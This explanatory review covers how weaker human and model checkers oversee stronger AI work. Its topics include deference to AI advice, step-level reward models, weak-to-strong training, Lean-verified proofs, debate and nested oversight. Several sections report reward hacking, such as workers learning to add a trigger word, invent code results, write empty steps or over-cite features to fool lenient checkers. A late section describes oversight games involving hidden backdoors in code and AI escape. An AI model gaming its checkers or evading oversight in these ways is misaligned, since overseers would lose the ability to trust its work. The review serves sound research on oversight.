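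The likely reason is that a wrong answer can contain many true statements, and confirming any of them may make the conclusion seem more likely to be right. A step checker can make the same mistake. Suppose 75% of a worker's ten-step solutions are entirely right and the rest each contain one wrong step. Confirming one step chosen at random should raise the checker's confidence in the whole solution only from 75% to 77%, and confirming five should raise it to 86%. If mistakes tend to be in the steps that are hardest to check, confirming the easy ones should raise it even less.

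Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and were right 73% of the time, but their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who had seen the answers. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than anyone in the larger group, and two scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and chance may have played a part, but deference would produce this pattern, because following the model helps weak researchers and holds back the best ones.

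In an earlier experiment, 192 people with little knowledge of the subjects each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's original answer by 4.5 when that answer was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. So they did not defer blindly, but the discussion still made wrong answers more convincing. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, while the model alone scored 75%.

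In 72 conversations, the participant ended up right even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had drawn out contradictions or combined useful information from several lines of questioning. That approach may fail with a stronger model whose wrong answers are consistent. All of these experiments measured verdicts on whole answers, so it is unclear how much smaller the effect would be if people had to judge each step.

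### Arguments, explanations and judging first

Before talking to GPT-3.5, half of the participants read arguments it had written for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's original answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had not read the arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. Kenton and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that weaker models acting as judges also did better on wrong answers when they saw both sides, but worse on right ones. Hearing the opposing case reduces both justified and unjustified trust. Models also have biases of their own that lead them to accept wrong work, such as favouring answers similar to theirs.

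AI literacy training may not be enough to stop people from deferring to a model. In one trial in Sánchez's review, a model's wrong advice still misled physicians who had received this training.

Another remedy is to have checkers record their own judgment before they see the worker's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study by Pesapane and colleagues that compared this order with showing the AI's suggestion first. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion first, they followed it in 36.1% of the altered cases. When they judged first, they still switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9%. The least experienced radiologists were the most affected in both orders, though each experience group had only two members.

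Judging first therefore made little difference here, and it did not stop Rainey and colleagues' students or Recchia and colleagues' freelancers from moving towards wrong answers. But it leaves a record of the checker's independent opinion, so someone else can see where the checker changed their mind and send those cases to arbitration.

In Pesapane and colleagues' study, showing a heatmap of the image areas that influenced the AI halved both rates, to 17.8% and 17.2%. The readings with heatmaps came last, so practice may have contributed. In Rainey and colleagues' study, heatmaps instead lowered accuracy on X-rays that showed an abnormality, from about 66% to 58%. Their AI was much less accurate, and its maps may have drawn attention to the wrong places.

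### What blinding costs

Blinding prevents deference, but it usually leaves more disagreements to settle. In Cooper and colleagues' data, blinded pairs disagreed on 3.57% of women and sighted pairs on 3.37%, so blinding sent about two more cases per 1,000 to arbitration. After arbitration, the programme recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded (3.96% compared with 4.16%), and a larger share of those recalled had cancer (22.1% compared with 20.6%). The number of cancers found did not differ significantly.

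Blinding may not have caused all of this improvement. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, although they had no earlier verdict to copy. Centres that used blinding may have had more experienced staff or different patients, but the recall result was similar at the six centres that used both blinded and unblinded reading.

Blinding has a bigger downside when a programme recalls everyone whom either reader flags. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study of such a programme, where blinded pairs found 83.1% of cancers and sighted pairs found 75.5%. Blinding led to four more false recalls per 1,000 women and 0.6 fewer cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which is roughly seven extra false recalls for each such cancer avoided. It also led to more benign biopsies. When the researchers later had a third reader arbitrate disagreements, blinded pairs no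 longer caused more recalls than sighted pairs, but their advantage in finding cancers fell from 7.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

Blinding also removes a chance to learn from a better reader. de Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could start as sighted second readers for this reason, though their verdicts would then be a weaker check.

Step review can use only part of this remedy, because the checker has to see the steps. It can still hide the worker's identity, stated confidence and final answer from the checker, as well as any earlier checker's verdict. A checker could also work out each step before reading the worker's version, but that takes about as much effort as doing the task and requires the skill to do it. It can also mislead a weaker checker, as it did when GPT-4o relied on its own wrong answers in Krumdick and colleagues' test.

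## Training a model on the step verdicts of a weaker or stronger checker

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train a worker on a checker's verdicts. The worker writes several solutions to a problem, the checker scores them, and training makes the worker more likely to write whatever scored above the average for that problem. If the checker scores whole solutions, every step gets the same credit, including useless steps in a solution that succeeded by luck. If it scores individual steps, training can reward a good step even when the solution failed.

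A missed error does more harm here than when the checker only filters, because the worker learns to repeat it. Suppose the checker from the earlier examples, with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, reviews a worker who is initially right 80% of the time. Suppose also that in each round the worker learns to reproduce the accepted answers in the proportions in which they passed. The table shows the worker's accuracy with two versions of this checker. One makes its errors at random, while the other always misses one kind of mistake, which accounts for 40% of the worker's wrong answers at the start, and catches all the rest.

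| Training rounds | Errors at random | One kind of mistake always missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 77.7% |
| 22 | nearly 100% | 49.6% |

Before training, the two checkers have identical rates, and the first round gives the same result as filtering. In later rounds, the second checker always passes the mistake it cannot detect but passes right answers only 90% of the time, so the mistake gradually replaces right answers.

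### Random and systematic errors

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses the random case with a simplified model of reinforcement learning. In this model, accuracy rises towards 100% if the catch rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, and falls towards zero if it is lower. The same condition determines whether retrying helps. As long as the catch rate stays higher, a worse checker slows learning but doesn't change the final accuracy. The worker must sometimes be right at the start, because training can only reinforce answers that the worker sometimes writes.

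False alarms slow the last part of training most. With a perfect checker, doubling the training time eventually cuts the remaining errors to a quarter, but with random false alarms it only halves them. When Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write Python with artificial errors in the rewards, its accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicted. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with such errors mainly affecting the speed of training.

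Real checkers tend to repeat the same mistakes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums of decimal numbers and built consistent errors into the checker. When the checker rejected right answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format and then caught up. When it accepted wrong answers close to the true value, the models learned to give approximate answers. By about training step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the models had little left to learn from.

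Another checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly sound working, and accuracy levelled off below its usual level. When it was "python", they learned to write something that looked like code with an invented result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. This could happen even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers. In one comparison, a checker with more errors did less harm than one with fewer, because its errors were spread evenly on both sides of the right answer. A catch rate measured before training therefore cannot show whether a checker is safe to train on.

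### Scoring a step by the progress it makes

A step verdict need not be "right" or "wrong". Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, score a step by how much it changes the chance of solving the problem. They measure this chance with a second model, the prover, which takes over the solution and tries to finish it. If *s* is the solution so far and *a* is the next step, the score is

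A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Before the step, the prover's chance of reaching the right answer is V(s), and after the step it is Q(s, a). The researchers estimated both from many attempts by the prover, marked against an answer key. They then trained a model, called a process advantage verifier, to predict the score without running the prover.

Earlier methods used Q alone, which reflects the steps that came before as well as the step being scored. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 55% to 50% and another raises it from 20% to 40%. The first step has the higher Q, 50% against 40%, even though it made success less likely. A is the change in the chance of success, so the two steps score −5 and +20 percentage points.

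The score is only useful if the step makes a difference to the prover. Here is how the same bad step might look to three provers:

| Prover | Success before the step | Success after the step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 95% | 94% | −1 point |
| Middling | 50% | 30% | −20 points |
| Very weak | 1% | 1% | 0 |

A bad step barely changes the success rate of the very strong prover, which can recover from almost any mistake, or of the very weak one, which fails with or without it. Such small differences are also hard to measure. With 100 attempts before the step and 100 after it, the middling prover's drop is about three times its standard error. Measuring the very strong prover's one-point drop as clearly would take about 9,000 attempts before the step and 9,000 after it.

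In reinforcement learning, using the worker as its own prover adds no new information, because training on final answers already credits steps, on average, by how much they change the worker's chance of success. Setlur and colleagues therefore reward each step with the worker's chance of success plus a multiple of how much the step changes a different prover's chance of success.

### When a weaker prover helps

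A prover can be worse than the worker and still separate good steps from bad ones. For example, a strong worker might succeed 90% of the time after one step and 88% after another, while a weaker prover succeeds 40% and 10% of the time. The prover's success rates differ by 30 points and the worker's by only 2, but both rank the steps in the same order. If the prover's rates were reversed, it would push the worker towards the worse step.

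Setlur and colleagues prove a version of this. The guaranteed improvement from one training update grows with the variance of the prover's scores across the steps the worker might take, and shrinks if those scores conflict too much with the worker's own chances. They call a prover complementary if its scores vary enough without conflicting too much. The proof assumes exact values for every possible step, a simple worker that stores a separate preference for each choice, and small updates. Real training meets none of these assumptions exactly, so the theorem is more useful for choosing a prover than for predicting a gain.

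One way to get a suitable prover is to give the worker K attempts and count a success if any is right. If the worker's chance of success with one attempt is 10% after one step and 20% after another, four attempts raise these to 34% and 59%, so the difference grows from 10 points to 25. With 32 attempts, they become 97% and almost 100%, and the difference shrinks to about 3 points. In tests with a 2B version of Google's Gemma 2, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

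The researchers also used the 2B, 9B and 27B models as provers for one another. In a search guided by the scores, the worker proposed several next steps and kept the most promising. The 2B worker did best with the 9B prover and the 9B worker with the 27B prover, but the 27B worker did better with the 9B prover than with itself. The test included no model larger than 27B, so this result does not show that a weaker prover beats a stronger one. Guided search was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome checker to pick the best of many finished solutions.

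The reinforcement learning results are stronger evidence. The 2B prover was a better choice than the 9B prover for both the 2B and 9B workers. Training with its scores raised accuracy by at least 6% more than training on outcomes alone and needed about a sixth as many samples. Both workers soon became better than their provers, but the fixed scores continued to help.

However, the answer key determines whether an answer is right, and the weak prover only shows which steps make the right answer easier to reach. The result therefore does not show that a weak checker can train a strong worker on problems whose answers nobody knows.

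### Progress and correctness

A step can make progress and still be wrong, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. A prover that is good at adding fractions but bad at simplifying them might succeed 60% of the time before this step and 90% after it, so the mistake would score +30 points. Training would discourage this method only if the worker's problems also included fractions for which it gives the wrong answer, such as 36/64.

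Setlur and colleagues aim to find correct final answers, and they argue that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach one. They therefore accept that rewarding progress can reward such steps. That may be reasonable for a competition problem with a short answer. But the steps in a proof or a set of accounts also need to be correct, and a developer who rewards only progress may get work that reaches the right result but contains mistakes.

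A worker rewarded only for correctness can avoid mistakes by doing nothing. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a worker trained on a checker that penalised wrong steps learned to write a single empty opening sentence, which earned full marks without solving the problem. Workers can also change how they divide a solution into steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes workers that split simple operations into many tiny steps to raise their share of correct ones. Under a different reward formula, workers put the whole solution into one step.

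*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves that a checker that requires each step to be valid and to make progress can make a weak worker reliable without retraining it. The gain comes from retrying single steps, as in the earlier 50-step example. A worker with a 50% chance of writing each step well has about a one-in-a-million chance of writing 20 good steps in a row, but with a perfect checker it finishes after about 40 attempts at single steps. Several workers can also share the job, as long as at least one of them always has a reasonable chance of writing the next step.

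The checker in the proof starts out imperfect and learns from an expert who marks steps. The result requires that:

- someone can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it;
- a perfect checker exists among the candidates the learner considers;
- on most problems, the worker can always continue a good partial solution with at least some minimum probability.

The finished system gives either a solution or "I don't know". The checker's missed errors limit how often the solution is wrong, while its false alarms mostly lead to more "I don't know" answers. Avoiding missed errors completely can mean making many more mistakes during learning. With 1,024 candidate checkers, a learner that tolerates both kinds of error makes at most 10 mistakes before finding the right one. In the worst case, a learner that must never pass a wrong step makes 1,023. If it is allowed to pass a single wrong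 step, that worst case falls to one mistake.

Balcan and colleagues also prove that the checker should learn from the situations its own verdicts create, because wrongly rejecting a step may lead the worker to respond with something that never appears in records of an expert at work. These results are theoretical, and the expert is better than the worker at judging steps, so the proof supports training a checker on the verdicts of a more skilled expert, not using a checker that is less skilled than the worker.

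### Step scores as a fallback

Many problems have final answers that are easy to check, but a worker can't learn from those checks when every attempt fails. A worker that solves a problem 5% of the time and writes eight answers gets all eight wrong in 66% of cases. All eight then score zero, so none is better than the average. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) report in *VeriGate* that this happened on 46% of a standard set of mathematics problems with a 1.5B Qwen model, and still on 40% after one pass of training.

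When the worker gets some answers to a problem right and others wrong, the method trains it on the final answers alone. The method uses step scores only when all the answers are wrong. A process reward model then scores the steps, and each step receives its own score plus the scores of all later steps. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 gives its steps totals of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The method compares these totals with the average for all the steps written for that problem, so good steps followed by other good steps gain the most.

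The table shows the 1.5B worker's average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems after training with different signals.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only, standard method | 24.8% |
| Final answers only, improved method (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6% |
| Step scores multiplied into one score per solution, always | 10.0% |
| The same score, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
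| VeriGate's step totals, always | 21.7% |
| VeriGate's step totals, only when all answers are wrong | 27.8% |

Always using step scores did worse than ignoring them. Using them only on problems where every answer was wrong made the biggest difference, and how they were combined mattered less. VeriGate beats the standard method by 3.0 points for the smaller worker and 1.6 points for a 7B worker. The paper reports these as average gains of about 20% and 12%, measured relative to each starting score. About two-thirds of the smaller worker's gain comes from one set of competition problems, and the improved outcome-only method comes within 1.2 points of VeriGate. Falling back on step scores when every answer is wrong seems to help, but not by much.

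Scoring the worker with a second checker can show whether it has overfit to the first. On a set of hard problems, the worker trained on multiplied step scores averaged 0.51 from the process reward model used in training but 0.03 from a different one. For VeriGate, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14. Final-answer accuracy was below 2% for both, so this comparison is stronger evidence about overfitting to the checker than about better mathematics.

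Agrawal, Liu and Huang prove that shifting or stretching all the scores for a problem equally does not affect their method. But splitting steps changes the scores unequally, since longer solutions get larger totals, so the method may still reward the tiny steps seen in *ScalePRM*.

### Training against a weak checker

Over-optimisation occurs when a worker's score keeps rising after its real performance has stopped improving. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how this depends on the size of the scoring model, using another model's scores as a stand-in for real performance. More recent experiments compare weak and strong checkers directly.

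Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7B Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. A checker marked each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it mentioned a particular risk. Before training, the weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of the medical criteria, and the strong checker, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92%.

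The researchers regularly examined the criteria that the checker had just begun to mark as met. With the weak checker, all three panel members rejected 39% of these on medical questions early in training and 65% at the end. With the strong checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The final gap between the checkers was more than 40 points, although their agreement rates had differed by nine points before training.

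The gap grew by about 25 points for 14B and 32B workers too. Larger workers did not exploit the weak checker more over this range, which suggests that the relative skill of checker and worker is not all that matters, although size is only a rough measure of skill. On a medical benchmark, the worker trained with the weak checker peaked at training step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong checker was still improving at the end.

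Weak and strong checkers made similar mistakes, but the weak checker made them about seven times as often. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something it only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. A stronger checker also could not make up for a poor list of criteria. Judges who used the list preferred the trained worker, but the same kind of judges without it preferred the original model, whose answers were more concise and more accurate.

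These criteria are parts of an answer rather than steps of reasoning. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) came closer to steps by training a 4B model to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate exactly which features of the request had determined the decision, so they could score the reasons in every explanation. Exact scores raised the quality of the explanations from 0.73 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

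A lenient checker then replaced the exact one and tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The worker learned to cite nearly everything, in one case eight features when three were enough. The lenient checker scored the worker 0.94, while the true quality fell to 0.67. A checker that looked only at the decision gave no useful signal in 137 of 150 training steps because the worker always got the decision right. Random errors weakened the training. A language model used as a judge did about as well as the exact checker.

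Arunkumar and colleagues could predict which kind of failure would occur by measuring in advance how often the checker preferred the worse of two explanations and whether its mistakes were mostly lenient or mostly strict. The lenient checker preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time. It did some damage in all ten further runs, but the amount varied and the researchers could not explain why. They trained only small models on one narrow task, so the test is better for flagging a risky checker than for predicting the outcome of training.

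Lenient mistakes did more damage than strict ones for the same amount of error. This counts against weak step checkers, which passed nearly every step on Hard2Verify. In the overwriting example, by contrast, false alarms did the most harm. Strictness is not always safer during training either. In an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues that the paper cites, random false alarms did more damage than random missed errors, which fits the slow final stage in Rad and colleagues' model.

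### What a stronger worker learns from a weaker supervisor

In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that a strong model trained only on a weaker model's labels could become more accurate than the weaker one. Developers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. It need not contradict the results on over-optimisation, because the worker in this set-up is trained to copy labels on given examples, not to search for new answers that its supervisor will wrongly accept.

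Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain the gain by which of the supervisor's errors the worker can learn. Suppose a supervisor gives lower marks to untidy handwriting. A worker that sees only typed text cannot learn this habit, so the errors partly cancel out over many examples. If the supervisor instead gives lower marks to short answers, the worker can see the pattern and will copy it. The first supervisor is a better teacher for this worker, even if both are equally accurate.

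Li and Cai calculate the effect exactly for workers whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the worker trained on one set has an error of 3 and the worker trained on the other has an error of 6. They also prove that agreement among supervisors is not enough to identify the best one, even with unlimited unlabelled examples. Some correct labels are needed, and how many depends on how much the candidate supervisors differ in ways the worker can learn. Modern language models do not learn linearly, so these numbers do not apply to them directly. But Goel and colleagues also found that the benefit depends on how well supervisor and worker complement each other, not just on the supervisor's accuracy.

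The worker's earlier training matters too. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the answers in the answer key with the worker's own most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved when up to 70% of the key was wrong. Llama models did worse once half of it was wrong, and so did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in their training data.

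In mathematics, the Llama model often reached right answers through steps that did not support them. It learned the training answers quickly, including the wrong ones, but improved little on new problems. Rahman and colleagues then trained a 3B Llama model on more mathematics and on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. After that, it could learn from an answer key that was 70% wrong. Training it on final solutions without the reasoning did not have the same effect on most tests. They scored only final answers during reinforcement learning, so they did not test a step checker's verdicts. But the result suggests that a worker whose steps already support its answers can learn from a much worse checker.

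Some developers now try to use weak supervisors without making the worker imitate them. *DC-W2S* (2026) trains a process reward model for biology from unreliable labels by selecting the most useful examples. According to *Allspark* (2026), several recent methods pass on only the change that training made to the weak model, not all of its behavior. In one such method, described in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a separate checker still judges which of the stronger worker's answers are right and should be reinforced. The method strengthens the updates that point in the same direction as the weak model's earlier improvement. The worker learned in fewer updates than with existing methods and outperformed the weak model, while its writing stayed closer to that of a model trained by the checker alone.

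## Ways for a weaker checker to check stronger work

When a checker is less skilled than the worker, the worker can present the work in a form that takes less skill to check, another model can argue against the work, or the checker can pass difficult cases to someone more skilled. Each kind of help works only while the checker can still do the rest of the checking.

### Proofs that a small program can check

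Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Every Lean proof reduces to a chain of small steps, each of which must follow one of a fixed set of rules. One rule, for example, allows a proof to conclude B after establishing A and "if A, then B". A small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. The kernel does not search for proofs, and it can check one without an explanation of why it works. MIT lecture notes on Lean therefore treat everything outside the kernel, including code from language models, as untrusted search, where a bad suggestion wastes time but will not be accepted by the kernel.

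In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a quantum computing problem open for more than 15 years. The result implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), a system running an unreleased Anthropic model had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

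When Scott Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he did not yet understand the proof of the conjecture, which he had posed with Andris Ambainis. He explains that he believed the proof because Lean had certified it and human experts had studied and understood it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written an exposition. The certificate showed that the proof was valid, but people had to explain the ideas. In 2019, Aaronson had blogged about an attempted solution that had no certificate and turned out to be wrong.

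The gap between worker and checker can be much wider than this. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November 2026, runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take a person about 590 days. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent kernel accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

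The model checkers in earlier sections missed more mistakes as workers improved, because the mistakes became subtler. The kernel avoids this problem because a subtle error breaks a rule just as an obvious one does. A stronger worker might still find a flaw in the kernel itself. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes precautions against this. Volunteers ran several checkers written in different programming languages, including two checkers that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. They also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

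### What people still have to check

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement says what people meant. Mathematicians believe, for example, that however far one counts, there is always a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. Nobody could call the following version a proof of that:

- For every number n, there is a larger number p such that, if p is prime, then p + 2 is prime.

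This is trivially true. Any larger p that is not prime satisfies it, because the condition "if p is prime" then doesn't apply. A worker could prove this version in a few lines, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

People therefore still have to read the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, but as *Asking the Right Question* (2026) points out, these are much shorter than the proof. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that the new proof proved exactly that statement. Sutherland's checks also showed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions added.

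A statement can also be correct but incomplete. Slides from Lean (2026) report that a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. That theorem would also hold for a program that copied every file without compressing it. The AI's version also passed the library's test suite, which is a separate reason to trust it.

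People can misread even a well-stated result. After PSI's announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson objected that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum speedup, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist.

Translating work into Lean used to be the main obstacle. Barkallah and colleagues wrote in 2026 that translating research mathematics can take experts months or years. More recently, Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The agents built on existing Lean libraries and projects, but for this proof people wrote no mathematics or Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem.

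Some work outside mathematics also follows rules precise enough to formalise. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written policy, such as a telephone company's customer service instructions. A language model turns the policy into a formal specification, writes programs that check an AI agent's steps against it, and proves in Lean that the programs match the specification. People then need to check only the specification. In a test based on telephone customer service, step checks generated from the policy raised a 30B Qwen model's task completion rate from 32% to 87%.

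Formal checking still has two weak points. A language model usually has to read the agent's reasoning and pick out the facts for the programs to check, and it may make mistakes. Some rules, such as an instruction to prioritise customer satisfaction, are also too vague to formalise well, so a formal check may have nothing precise to test, however good the worker is.

### Rewriting proofs as separate modules

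Barkallah and colleagues keep part of Lean's structure without requiring the worker to use a formal language. A language model rewrites an ordinary proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, all in plain English. It also notes which modules depend on which others. The method then has four stages:

1. The model compares the new version with the original and repairs any differences it finds.
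2. It checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it depends on are correct.
3. A final review decides which objections are serious and which steps of the original proof they affect.
4. The whole process runs several times, and a step fails if any run finds it wrong.

Breaking a proof into modules means the checker never has to keep all of it in view. On Hard2Verify, longer proofs did not have longer modules. With eight runs, the method caught about 90% of the wrong steps, the same as eight direct reviews of the original proofs. But it flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof, so a larger share of the steps it flagged were wrong. If that share were 80% for direct review, for example, it would be about 85% for the new method.

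On the 16 research proofs described earlier, the checker had to explain each error as well as find it. A single run found 66% of the errors with modules and 54% with direct review, at similar precision (77% and 76%). The set has only 24 errors, so the difference is about three errors and could be due to chance. Repeating the check raised the share of errors found to 71% with modules but hardly helped direct review.

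Barkallah and colleagues also tested the method on whole research papers. In 100 papers with errors that their authors later corrected, eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the known errors with or without the modules, although the modules did better. On 35 of these papers, the modules helped all three versions of GPT-5.4 tested, from the smallest to the full model, so the advantage did not disappear with a stronger checker. The researchers did not vary the worker's skill, so they did not directly test what happens as the gap grows.

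The rewriting takes skill, because a model that does not notice a gap in a proof may fill it in while rewriting and then approve its own repair. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training workers to write in modules from the start, so that the more skilled side would do this job. Some evidence suggests that workers can learn to be easier to check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues in which training a model to convince a weaker verifier also made its solutions easier for people to check in limited time.

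Checking work in smaller pieces does not guarantee a good overall verdict. Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments from 2020 in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Splitting work into modules also stops helping when one module contains a claim the checker cannot judge, like the accounting rule in the telephone lease.

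### Random checks

For some tasks, a checker can test the result without following the worker's method. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, models gained little from checking matrix multiplication, perhaps because they tended to repeat the calculation. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test that avoids repeating it. If a worker claims that A × B = C, the checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones, works out A × (B × r), and compares it with C × r. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes far less work than multiplying two large matrices.

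For example, suppose a worker multiplies A = (1, 2; 3, 4) by B = (5, 6; 7, 8), where semicolons separate the rows. The correct product is (19, 22; 43, 50), but the worker writes 51 instead of 50.

| Random list r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Catches the error |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Catches the error |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Misses it |
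| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Misses it |

A wrong product fails each check at least half the time, whatever the mistake, so five independent checks all miss it at most 1 time in 32. A more skilled or dishonest worker cannot raise that limit, as long as it answers before the checker picks the lists.

Few tasks have such an efficient test. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who checks a schedule by picking requirements at random, such as whether a speaker is free at a given time. If the schedule breaks only one of its 200 requirements, checking 20 of them has a 10% chance of finding the broken one.

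People also make mistakes while checking. If one failed check is enough to reject the work, even rare false alarms add up over the steps of a long solution. More checks catch more wrong answers but also reject more right ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that several small checks can keep both kinds of error within set limits when one big check with the same total effort cannot, provided each small check is easier by enough to make up for dividing the effort. Their calculations assume a difficulty for each check, and their simulations involved no people.

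### Debate and critique

A critic is a model that looks for flaws in the work and reports them to the checker. The checker can then judge whether a reported flaw is real, which often takes less skill than finding one. In the olympiad solution that confused two statements about signs, a critic could point to the set {1, −2}. Even a checker who had not thought of this set can confirm that it meets the first condition but not the second.

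In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. A single adviser defending a wrong answer has no reason to mention the evidence against it. Supporters of debate hope that a judge weaker than the models can follow the dispute to one small point and settle it.

The experiments that Zhang and colleagues review give some support to both critiques and debate. Model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In several studies, judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser had hidden the relevant evidence. But in one fact-checking study, a language model's explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

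Critique stops helping when the critic misses the mistake or the checker cannot tell a good objection from a bad one. A critic as skilled as the worker may catch more mistakes, unless it makes the same ones, as similar models often do. But its false objections will also be more convincing, so the checker may find them harder to reject. The absence of an objection is weak evidence that the work is right, unless someone has measured how often the critic finds known mistakes.

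### Oversight across a large gap

Engels and colleagues tried to predict how oversight changes with the skill gap. In their model, a player's rating in a game is flat at low and high levels of general ability and rises in between. Each game has one such curve for checkers and another for workers. If both sides improve equally in general ability, the rating rises more for the side whose curve is steeper. They estimated the curves by having models play four games against one another, and used a public leaderboard to measure general ability.

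They then calculated how well nested oversight would work, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted checker of a still stronger one, and so on. Every check in the chain has to succeed. The table gives their estimates for a total gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the checker has to do | How ratings change with general ability | Estimated success |
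|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two models is arguing for the right answer | The checker's rises, the worker's stays flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of five, find the one player who is secretly an enemy | Both rise, the checker's faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program with a deliberately hidden flaw | Both rise, the worker's faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | The checker's rises, the worker's stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

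Debate has the highest of the four estimates, at 51.7%, but this is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin wins half the time. In the other games, random players almost never win. All four estimates fall further for stronger workers.

Adding a step to a chain of checks helps only if it makes each check easier by enough to offset the added chance of failure. Suppose both lines rise one point for each point of general ability, and a checker starts 400 points ahead of an equally able worker because the game favours checkers. One check across the full 400-point gap then succeeds 50% of the time. With two checks across 200 points each, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three checks, the chance that all succeed falls to 56%. If the game does not favour checkers, one check succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of two only 6%.

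There are several reasons to doubt that these figures predict the review of real work:

- The workers were following instructions to deceive or escape. An ordinary worker makes mistakes without trying to hide them, while a model that really wanted to deceive might behave differently from one playing a part.
- The hidden flaws in Backdoor Code only had to get past automatic tests and the model checker, and many were obvious to people. Stronger models wrote more flaws that worked, but the working ones were no harder to detect.
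- The debaters' flat rating partly reflects the game's design, since the model arguing for the right answer becomes more persuasive along with its opponent. The game also assumes that the two debaters don't cooperate to fool the judge.
- The researchers calculated the results for chains from single games. In a real chain, a blind spot in the first checker could carry over to the next.

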